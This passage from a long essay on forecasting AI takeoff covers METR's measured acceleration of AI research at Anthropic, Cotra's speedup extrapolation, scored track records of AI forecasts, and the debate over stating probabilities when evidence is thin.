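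The authors offered possible explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. In August, they had begun to simulate the time needed to train a new AI model before anyone can use the latest software improvements. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model and may have made the surprise larger.

Other forecasters had expected slower progress too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, partly because people at the companies had been saying much the same for months and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He thought anyone who had to revise their forecast a lot in November had already made a mistake.

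### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it is speeding up progress. She derives the researcher speedup from the progress speedup in three steps.

1. Researchers improve software, but growth in computing power also raises a model's abilities. If software normally provides half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.
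2. Software improvements need experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so just keeping up the new pace takes more and more research. After several months, Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

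Cotra uses "10 times" to mean that every researcher gets ten days' work done each day. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. If AI keeps improving, the researchers speed up further, which improves AI faster still. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Her figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, but the match adds little support. The staff gave their estimates in informal polls on the company's chat system, and Brinsa notes that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People can overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run.

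Cotra calls her figure of 10 times very uncertain, and small changes to her assumptions change it a lot. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4 times, as in the analysis with all developers, and software provides half of normal growth, then software has to improve 1.8 times as fast. That implies a speed-up in researchers' work of about 3 times before the third step. If the overall pace has doubled instead, the same calculation gives 9 times, and if experiments also matter twice as much as researchers' work, it gives 27. Nobody has measured the relative importance of experiments and researchers' work precisely enough to choose among these figures.

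The third step also counts against a simple extrapolation, because the same diminishing returns that imply a large speed-up today will make each further gain harder. Progress compounds only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty does. In the simplest model, *r* indicates whether this happens.

### Failed numbers and corrected ones

Yudkowsky's example of something nobody could predict was that "the doubling time of this exponential should be cut in half". METR's central estimate for Anthropic is almost exactly such a halving. Less than three months earlier, the best-developed numerical model of takeoff had assigned a probability of under 4% to the part of the acceleration that came from AI. A result with a probability of 4% carries about 4.6 bits of surprise, far more than the one or two bits Hanson would have allowed if his series of growth jumps failed. The episode favours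 Yudkowsky on precise numbers.

His own forecast that things should speed up also fits the result, but the result gives it little support, because a speed-up of almost any size would have fitted. Lifland and colleagues had written down a probability for a speed-up of that size by that month, so they could see that they had expected too little, and roughly by how much.

The result might still be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate at Anthropic was 1.3 times the old rate. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.24 times, which is inside Greenblatt's range and would have left less for the AI Futures Model to explain.

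Bayes' rule shows how much the authors' reaction depended on their trust in METR and in the model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance, and a report like METR's is three times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The report then raises the probability to only about 11%. To raise it to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real. The authors raised their estimate well above 11%, so they either thought METR's judgement very reliable or had never fully believed the model's 4%. Doubting the 4% would be reasonable, because a model can be wrong in ways that its own probabilities leave out, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about calculated risks.

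Revising the forecasts this quickly is risky because the new dates rely on one company's figure for one year, which most people can't check. Changing them was still right, because a model that had just made a wrong prediction was a poor reason to keep the old dates. But the new dates should also have wide ranges, and the methods that produced them already give dates more than a year apart.

Observers can test the revised forecasts much sooner than most claims about takeoff. If no company has anything like a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the November forecasts will have made the opposite error and predicted it too early. Repeated measurements like METR's could also provide evidence about *r* before then. If AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic and the pace stays at about twice the old rate, improvements are getting harder to find about as fast as AI is getting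 better at finding them. If the pace doubles again without faster growth in computing power, AI's ability is rising faster than the difficulty.

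## How forecasts about AI have turned out

The AI Futures Project's model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up that its authors accepted in November 2026, but one bad surprise doesn't show that numerical forecasts of AI usually fail. People have made such forecasts for years, and enough of them have now reached their target dates to compare them with what happened.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only a little off, because anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. But eighteen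 months is three times as long as six, so the error could be large in proportion.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
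| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two rows, but his forecasts were still far too low. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He may still prove too optimistic about revenue. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

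He blames two mistakes. First, AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, although on a steadily rising logarithmic curve it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both. Neither mistake has much to do with AI being unprecedented, since he would have done better by extending the recent trend on the right scale.

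Some forecasters did get FrontierMath right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in a survey was that AI would score 40% by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. The score at the start was 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 model. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of computer use, where AI reached 72.6%, and they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Their success on FrontierMath, where Todd and most of his fellow panellists missed badly, suggests that using numbers didn't cause the panellists' error.

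A more general problem is that people often give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions that will come due in 2027, such as how well AI will do in programming contests. Readers could have answered "0 to 100" on that question, but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can contain the answer.

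### The surprise in mathematics

Few people expected AI to do important original mathematics as soon as it did. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

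A later forecast scored much better, but a forecast with a distant deadline can come true and still hide a large error about timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI every month. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened within a year of publication, so the forecast lost only 0.7 bits. But if the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, they would have given only 4% to the first year.

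Other forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. That forecast was about nine months too early, compared with about 28 years too late for the median researcher in the 2024 survey.

### The 2022 tournament and the later panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that have since happened.

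| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected and this raised all of them. Each group therefore made something closer to one big mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

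Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on questions in the experts' own fields, so the experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that they were better forecasters. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

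Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, over two or three years, a mechanical outside view did as well as people who had thought about the details. Yudkowsky could accept this result, since he objected only to extending a trend after its causes change.

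Forecasters had also underestimated benchmark scores before the tournament. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual score on MATH was far out in the upper tail of forecasters' distributions. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to guess too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in another tournament also underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

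Forecasters have since raised their estimates of how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its monthly panel from April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' had risen more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

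Experts again underestimated the pace of progress on at least one question. METR's time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, whereas the AI Futures Project had just estimated four to four and a half months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

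The panel expects AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation to arrive much later. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Both dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for AI able to automate all white-collar work, and the two descriptions are too similar to explain such a gap. The panel's record is a reason to expect its date to prove too late, but nobody knows by how much, because an error of a few months on a benchmark could correspond to an error of two years or twenty on a question like this.

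### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI 2027 scenario contains both numerical and descriptive forecasts by the same people, which allows a rare comparison of the two kinds. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and graded each numerical one by pace. A pace of 100% means events kept up with the scenario, and 50% means they moved half as fast.

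Events moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted in its quantitative forecasts, so what took eight months in the scenario took about a year in reality. Most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. A July 2026 reassessment, using more data, raised the quantitative figure to about 75%. Todd, citing a later update by Lifland and colleagues, gives 70% to 90% and considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

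The qualitative forecasts faced easier tests than the numerical ones, so their apparent success doesn't show that they were better. The scenario predicted that coding AIs would increasingly take instructions through Slack or Teams, two workplace chat programs, and make substantial changes to code on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that people were using coding agents more autonomously, but not especially often in Slack or Teams, and judged the prediction correct in spirit. The scenario also predicted that the internet would be full of stories about AI agents bungling tasks in hilarious ways, which would have been a safe prediction in almost any recent year. Its numerical forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, so the forecast was too high, though a qualitative forecast that AI would get better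 at coding would have been correct.

The authors also graded their own forecasts. They published their reasoning and a spreadsheet of results, and they were strict enough to report a pace well below 100%. But deciding whether a vague prediction has come true leaves much more room for a generous reading than comparing 74.5 with 85.

Grading numerical forecasts involves choices too. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The time horizon of AI models grew at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Readers can see these choices, though, and redo the calculations with different ones.

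AI 2027, a scenario that many people considered extreme, predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For September 2026 it predicted $38 billion, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Within a year, a close forecast had become a large underestimate. A forecast without numbers, such as "revenue will grow very fast", would have been right both times and would not have shown the underestimate.

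Lifland and Kokotajlo could also use the error to correct the forecast, which would not have been possible if they had only predicted rapid progress. The scenario put the takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This correction assumes that the pace holds steady, and they have since moved their dates again.

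A simple count of correct predictions is less useful than either of these. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with predictions for the next year and grades them in the following one. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Being fully right 48% of the time would be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones, but readers can't tell how bold these were without a probability for each.

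### Scoring the 2008 debate

A critic searched the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, about 700 pages long, for predictions and scored those on topics where strong evidence had since appeared. The critic used only the reprinted debate and its later additions, to avoid picking each man's best or worst remarks from elsewhere. The verdict slightly favoured Hanson, but readers then disagreed about what several of the predictions had meant.

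One dispute was about whether AI systems can share what they have learned. Yudkowsky expected this to be very hard for systems of different designs, while Hanson expected them to do it routinely. The critic thought Hanson was right, because engineers often attach one trained network to another. Some readers sided with Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch.

The critic argued that the whole past decade counted against Yudkowsky's view of computing power. Yudkowsky had thought that insight mattered far more than hardware, but modern AI took off when people ran fairly old methods on much bigger computers. One defender replied that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress with today's methods on their own machines, though nobody can run that experiment. Others thought Hanson had been more wrong, since he had admired Lenat's project of typing in everyday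 facts by hand, and today's models learn from text instead.

One reader remarked that if people still argue over whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology from the start. This criticism applies to both men. Hanson insisted on well-tested concepts, but that didn't make his side remarks any easier to score. His one precise forecast, of an economy that doubles every week to month, can't be scored until another transition begins.

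### Christiano's challenge

In 2021 Christiano asked Yudkowsky for new predictions instead of arguing about old ones. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and suggested benchmark scores one, two and five years ahead, investment in AI, and the size of the improvements in new research papers. He expected to win because he thought trends break less often than Yudkowsky supposed. He thought their debate had stalled because Yudkowsky would not give probability distributions for anything measurable.

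Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over one of the world's best Go players had surprised people who believed in gradual progress. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky knew where such people would go wrong, he should be able to name the next case in advance. Christiano added that if the two of them expected the same things over the next five years, it would be unfair for Yudkowsky to cite those years afterwards as support for his view.

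Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight lines. In his scenario, business continues as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth stays smooth even as it ends the world. The two scenarios differ mainly at the end, when it is too late to collect on a bet. Yudkowsky compared the demand for early signs to asking how much *Homo erectus* had contributed to global warming. He also distrusted smooth trends because somebody can always find one in hindsight.

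The reply is coherent, because two theories can agree about everything up to a certain point and disagree completely about what follows. Lacking an early test doesn't make the theory that predicts a break less likely to be true, but it does mean that events before the break can't support it. People have to judge it on its arguments alone, and Yudkowsky can't count AlphaGo in its favour while saying that his view makes no distinctive predictions about such events.

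The point about hindsight is stronger than it may seem, and Christiano and Yudkowsky tested it on Go. Christiano found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit players use for handicaps) a year from 1980 to 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked this unit afterwards because it made progress look steady. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014. He then estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, had arrived perhaps ten years ahead of the trend, and agreed that this was a big jump. Because someone had written the trend down beforehand, it provided evidence against Christiano's own view, which a general belief in gradual progress could not have done.

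Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their views into comparable forecasts, even when both were willing. Christiano said he would be surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive on any road. But he added that cars might earn $10 billion sooner in some restricted setting, so both men could have been right even though they seemed to disagree.

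Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear difference between their forecasts before the end of the year. Christiano put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The July 2025 results favour Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two, or one bit. This is modest evidence, but it is clearer than anything the critic could draw from the 2008 debate, because Yudkowsky gave a number.

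### Records of older forecasts

Forecasts about other technologies have a more mixed record. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared past forecasts by method. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. However, forecasts from experts had the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, unlike the people who have recently underestimated AI.

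This division of labour resembles Yudkowsky's, since he claimed to know that AI would become powerful quickly but not when. But the study is only loosely relevant to his view, because it sorted forecasts by method, and an expert who gives a date without calculating it has still made a forecast with a number in it. Most of the technologies also developed under fairly ordinary conditions, whereas Yudkowsky recommended the weak inside view only where the causes had changed.

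A reader on LessWrong asked whether the weak inside view does considerably better than chance in those cases. Hanson agreed that somebody should collect a list of topics and dates, showing what each style of analysis suggested at the time and who turned out to be right. He doubted that the weak inside view would do well but said he would defer to systematic data. He noted that he was proposing an outside view of the question. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

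The evidence on whether reasoning about causes works better than relying on past cases consists of examples. In a 2010 exchange, one of Yudkowsky's critics said that people had repeatedly had good, detailed reasons to think the world was about to run out of coal, food or oil, yet economic growth continued. Yudkowsky suggested that these cases might be cherry-picked. He thought that the physicist Leo Szilard, on nuclear weapons, and the writers Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler, on the internet, had done better by reasoning about causes than people who relied on past cases, though he thought all three should have been less sure of themselves. His examples might have been cherry-picked too, and neither side had counted how many detailed stories about causes failed and were forgotten.

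### Forecasts of takeoff itself

Nearly all these scores concern AI before takeoff. Forecasts of benchmark results, revenue and time horizons can be checked every few months, but there are no results yet against which to check forecasts of how long takeoff will last. The closest thing to an early result is METR's measurement at Anthropic, which covers a period when people still did essential parts of the research.

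Accuracy on near-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. This could change as more questions are resolved. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AI with general human-level ability exists, and experts gave 9%.

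Some forecasters have now answered questions about takeoff more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions based on the idea that AI's contribution to AI research could lead to an explosion in its abilities. Companies have also made near-term forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It gave a precise date but described the AI loosely, so people may well disagree in 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

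AI systems may soon make such forecasts better than people do, but their record has the same gap. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

The direction of past errors doesn't show how fast takeoff will be either. If experts keep underestimating benchmark scores, advanced AI will probably also arrive sooner than they expect. But even if AI reaches human level in 2030 instead of 2050, it could then take two weeks or ten years to go far beyond that level.

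## Whether to state probabilities when evidence is thin

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone has seen a takeoff, and people disagree about whether they should use probabilities based on so little evidence. The best-known argument against using them is about the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but much of it also applies to takeoff. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction risk.

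A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for insurance. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can learn from these cases whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no event has a single correct set of past cases to compare it with.

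A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids, even though nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten humanity. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. No similar theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

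When evidence is thin, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Those judgements also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

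They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that an unexplained number doesn't provide one. They don't object to these forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

These are nearly the same categories as Yudkowsky's. Past cases give an outside view, a reliable theory gives a strong inside view, and a forecaster who has neither must rely on a loose picture of the causes. Yudkowsky and his critics agree that this picture can't support precise numbers. But Yudkowsky thinks it can support confident conclusions when the arguments favor one side strongly enough, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict AI development on that basis. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

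Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the blog where Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this, and the burden-of-proof principle isn't evidence for it.

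### Whether a track record can help

People often trust a forecaster's unexplained number because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't justify this trust when the events are very unlikely. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling from their scores which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on the square of the error.

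The conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks is too strong. The calculation behind it assumes questions of every level of difficulty, and only one in a hundred of them concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A thousand questions about unrelated rare events would be enough to expose the habit. If a forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, about ten should happen. If the true probabilities are one in a million, almost certainly none will, and the chance of that would be only about 1 in 23,000 if the forecaster's figures were right.

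Such a test would still not show that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI. This is less of a problem for forecasts of takeoff than for forecasts of extinction, because people can check predictions about how fast AI research is speeding up as the speedup happens. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are clearly defined and matter in the real world.

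### Probabilities for single events

An older objection is that a one-off event can't have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. Mellers and colleagues reply that people can report how strongly they believe, for example, that Greece will leave the eurozone, and that policy decisions rest on such beliefs anyway.

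Scott Alexander defends the same practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Experts might call it very unlikely that people will reach Mars by 2050, but they would say the same of Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, even though the three chances are very different. They could invent more phrases to distinguish these chances, but percentages already do this. He also argues that if Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives an event a 17% chance, people who act on that figure will do better over time than people who act on some other number. He sees no reason not to call such a number the probability of the event.

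Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but they doubt that anyone's figure for extinction has the useful properties that Samotsvety's figures have. Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or elections, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

He also argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. A person should give heads a 50% chance whether the coin is known to be fair or is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

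Two people might both say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one because they know it is fair and the other because they treat every possible bias as equally likely. After five heads in a row, the first should still say 50% for the next toss, but the second should say 86%. A takeoff forecast is more like the second person's estimate, so forecasters should say what would change their number and by how much.

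Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. A forecaster who knew nothing about takeoff could not give 50% each to "under a year", "one to ten years" and "over ten years", because the total would be 150%. The probability depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. This does not undermine Alexander's main point, because he thinks people know a good deal about AI and should start from that.

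### How people read words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%, but he discovered that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues what probability they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had approved the wording without agreeing on how likely an attack was. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, retells the story as a reason to use numbers.

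Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe a more serious case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote this expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

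Numbers don't prevent every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people turn precise figures back into vague feelings. But everyone knew Khan's figure and could argue about whether it was low, whereas Kennedy didn't know there was anything to argue about.

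### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when stated in vague language. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers scored the original forecasts, then rounded them to imitate various kinds of official language and scored them again. To imitate a scale with three levels of confidence, for example, they changed every probability above 67% to 83%.

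The table shows how much worse each group's Brier score became on the median question.

| Language imitated | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, official US scale | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Three levels of confidence | 7.3% | 3.6% | 55% |
| Two categories, such as "we judge that" | 22% | 9.9% | 142% |

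The superforecasters lost the most because their original probabilities contained the most information. Their percentage losses also look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Even untrained people made useful distinctions that two or three categories would have erased. Once the researchers allowed for overall skill, an hour of training in probability predicted who benefited most from precision, but being good with numbers or highly educated did not.

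Rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities towards the middle when they were below 14% or above 86% slightly improved the typical Brier score but worsened the average. On the logarithmic score, which penalises misplaced certainty more heavily, both the typical and average scores improved. These forecasters had often been overconfident, which is a reason for caution about extreme probabilities in particular.

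"Takeoff will be fast" resembles the study's two-category language, so the results suggest that a person who says only this may be withholding useful information. But the study covered clearly defined questions that closed an average of 76 days after each forecast. It can't show how many categories a forecaster can reliably tell apart when judging something decades away that has never happened. The evidence may support only two or three categories for such a judgment.

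### A formula for something that has never happened

Forecasters can calculate a probability from little more than the fact that an event hasn't occurred. Tom Davidson did this for the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He forecast when such AI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last, but his work shows how to derive a probability when there are no past successes to count.

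Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much research people have done and that they haven't yet succeeded. Davidson's simplest model treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out a rule for such cases. If every value of the unknown chance is equally likely at the start, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2, and after *n* failures the chance in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). It is as if the person had already seen two trials, one success and one failure. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking Semi-informative Priors*, Davidson generalised Laplace's rule so that the forecaster can choose the first-year chance. If that chance is 1/*k*, then in the version Davidson prefers

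chance of success next year = 1/(*k* + *n*)

To find the chance of success within the next *m* years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Nearly everything in the product cancels, which leaves

chance of success within *m* years = *m*/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The next table applies this to a 20-year period. One column starts in 1956, before any failures, and the other in 2026, after 70 failures.

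| First-year chance | Within 20 years, from 1956 | Within 20 years, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Davidson considers Laplace's 1/2 far too high, since nobody should have expected even odds of success in the first year of research. He favours a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based partly on how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. Within that range, 70 years of failure lower the forecast only modestly. A forecaster who starts with 1/300 would have given 6.3% in 1956 and would give 5.1% now, so the forecast depends mostly on the starting chance.

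Davidson's estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% if each year is a trial, 8% if trials depend on the amount of research people do, and 15% if they depend on the computing power they use. The last two are higher because research and computing power have both been growing quickly. He combined these versions using weights he set by intuition and got 8%, but other plausible choices give anything from 1% to 18%. He calls many of the inputs highly subjective.

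Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the formula still depends on judgement, but it shows what a person has to believe to reach a particular number. According to Davidson, the lack of success since 1956 isn't enough to justify a starting estimate for 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who goes lower must think that success already looked hundreds or thousands of years away in 1956. A reader can dispute that assumption more easily than an expert's unexplained 5%. The result is only a starting point, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI has come to human ability, and much more of that evidence exists now than in 2021.

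### A range of probabilities

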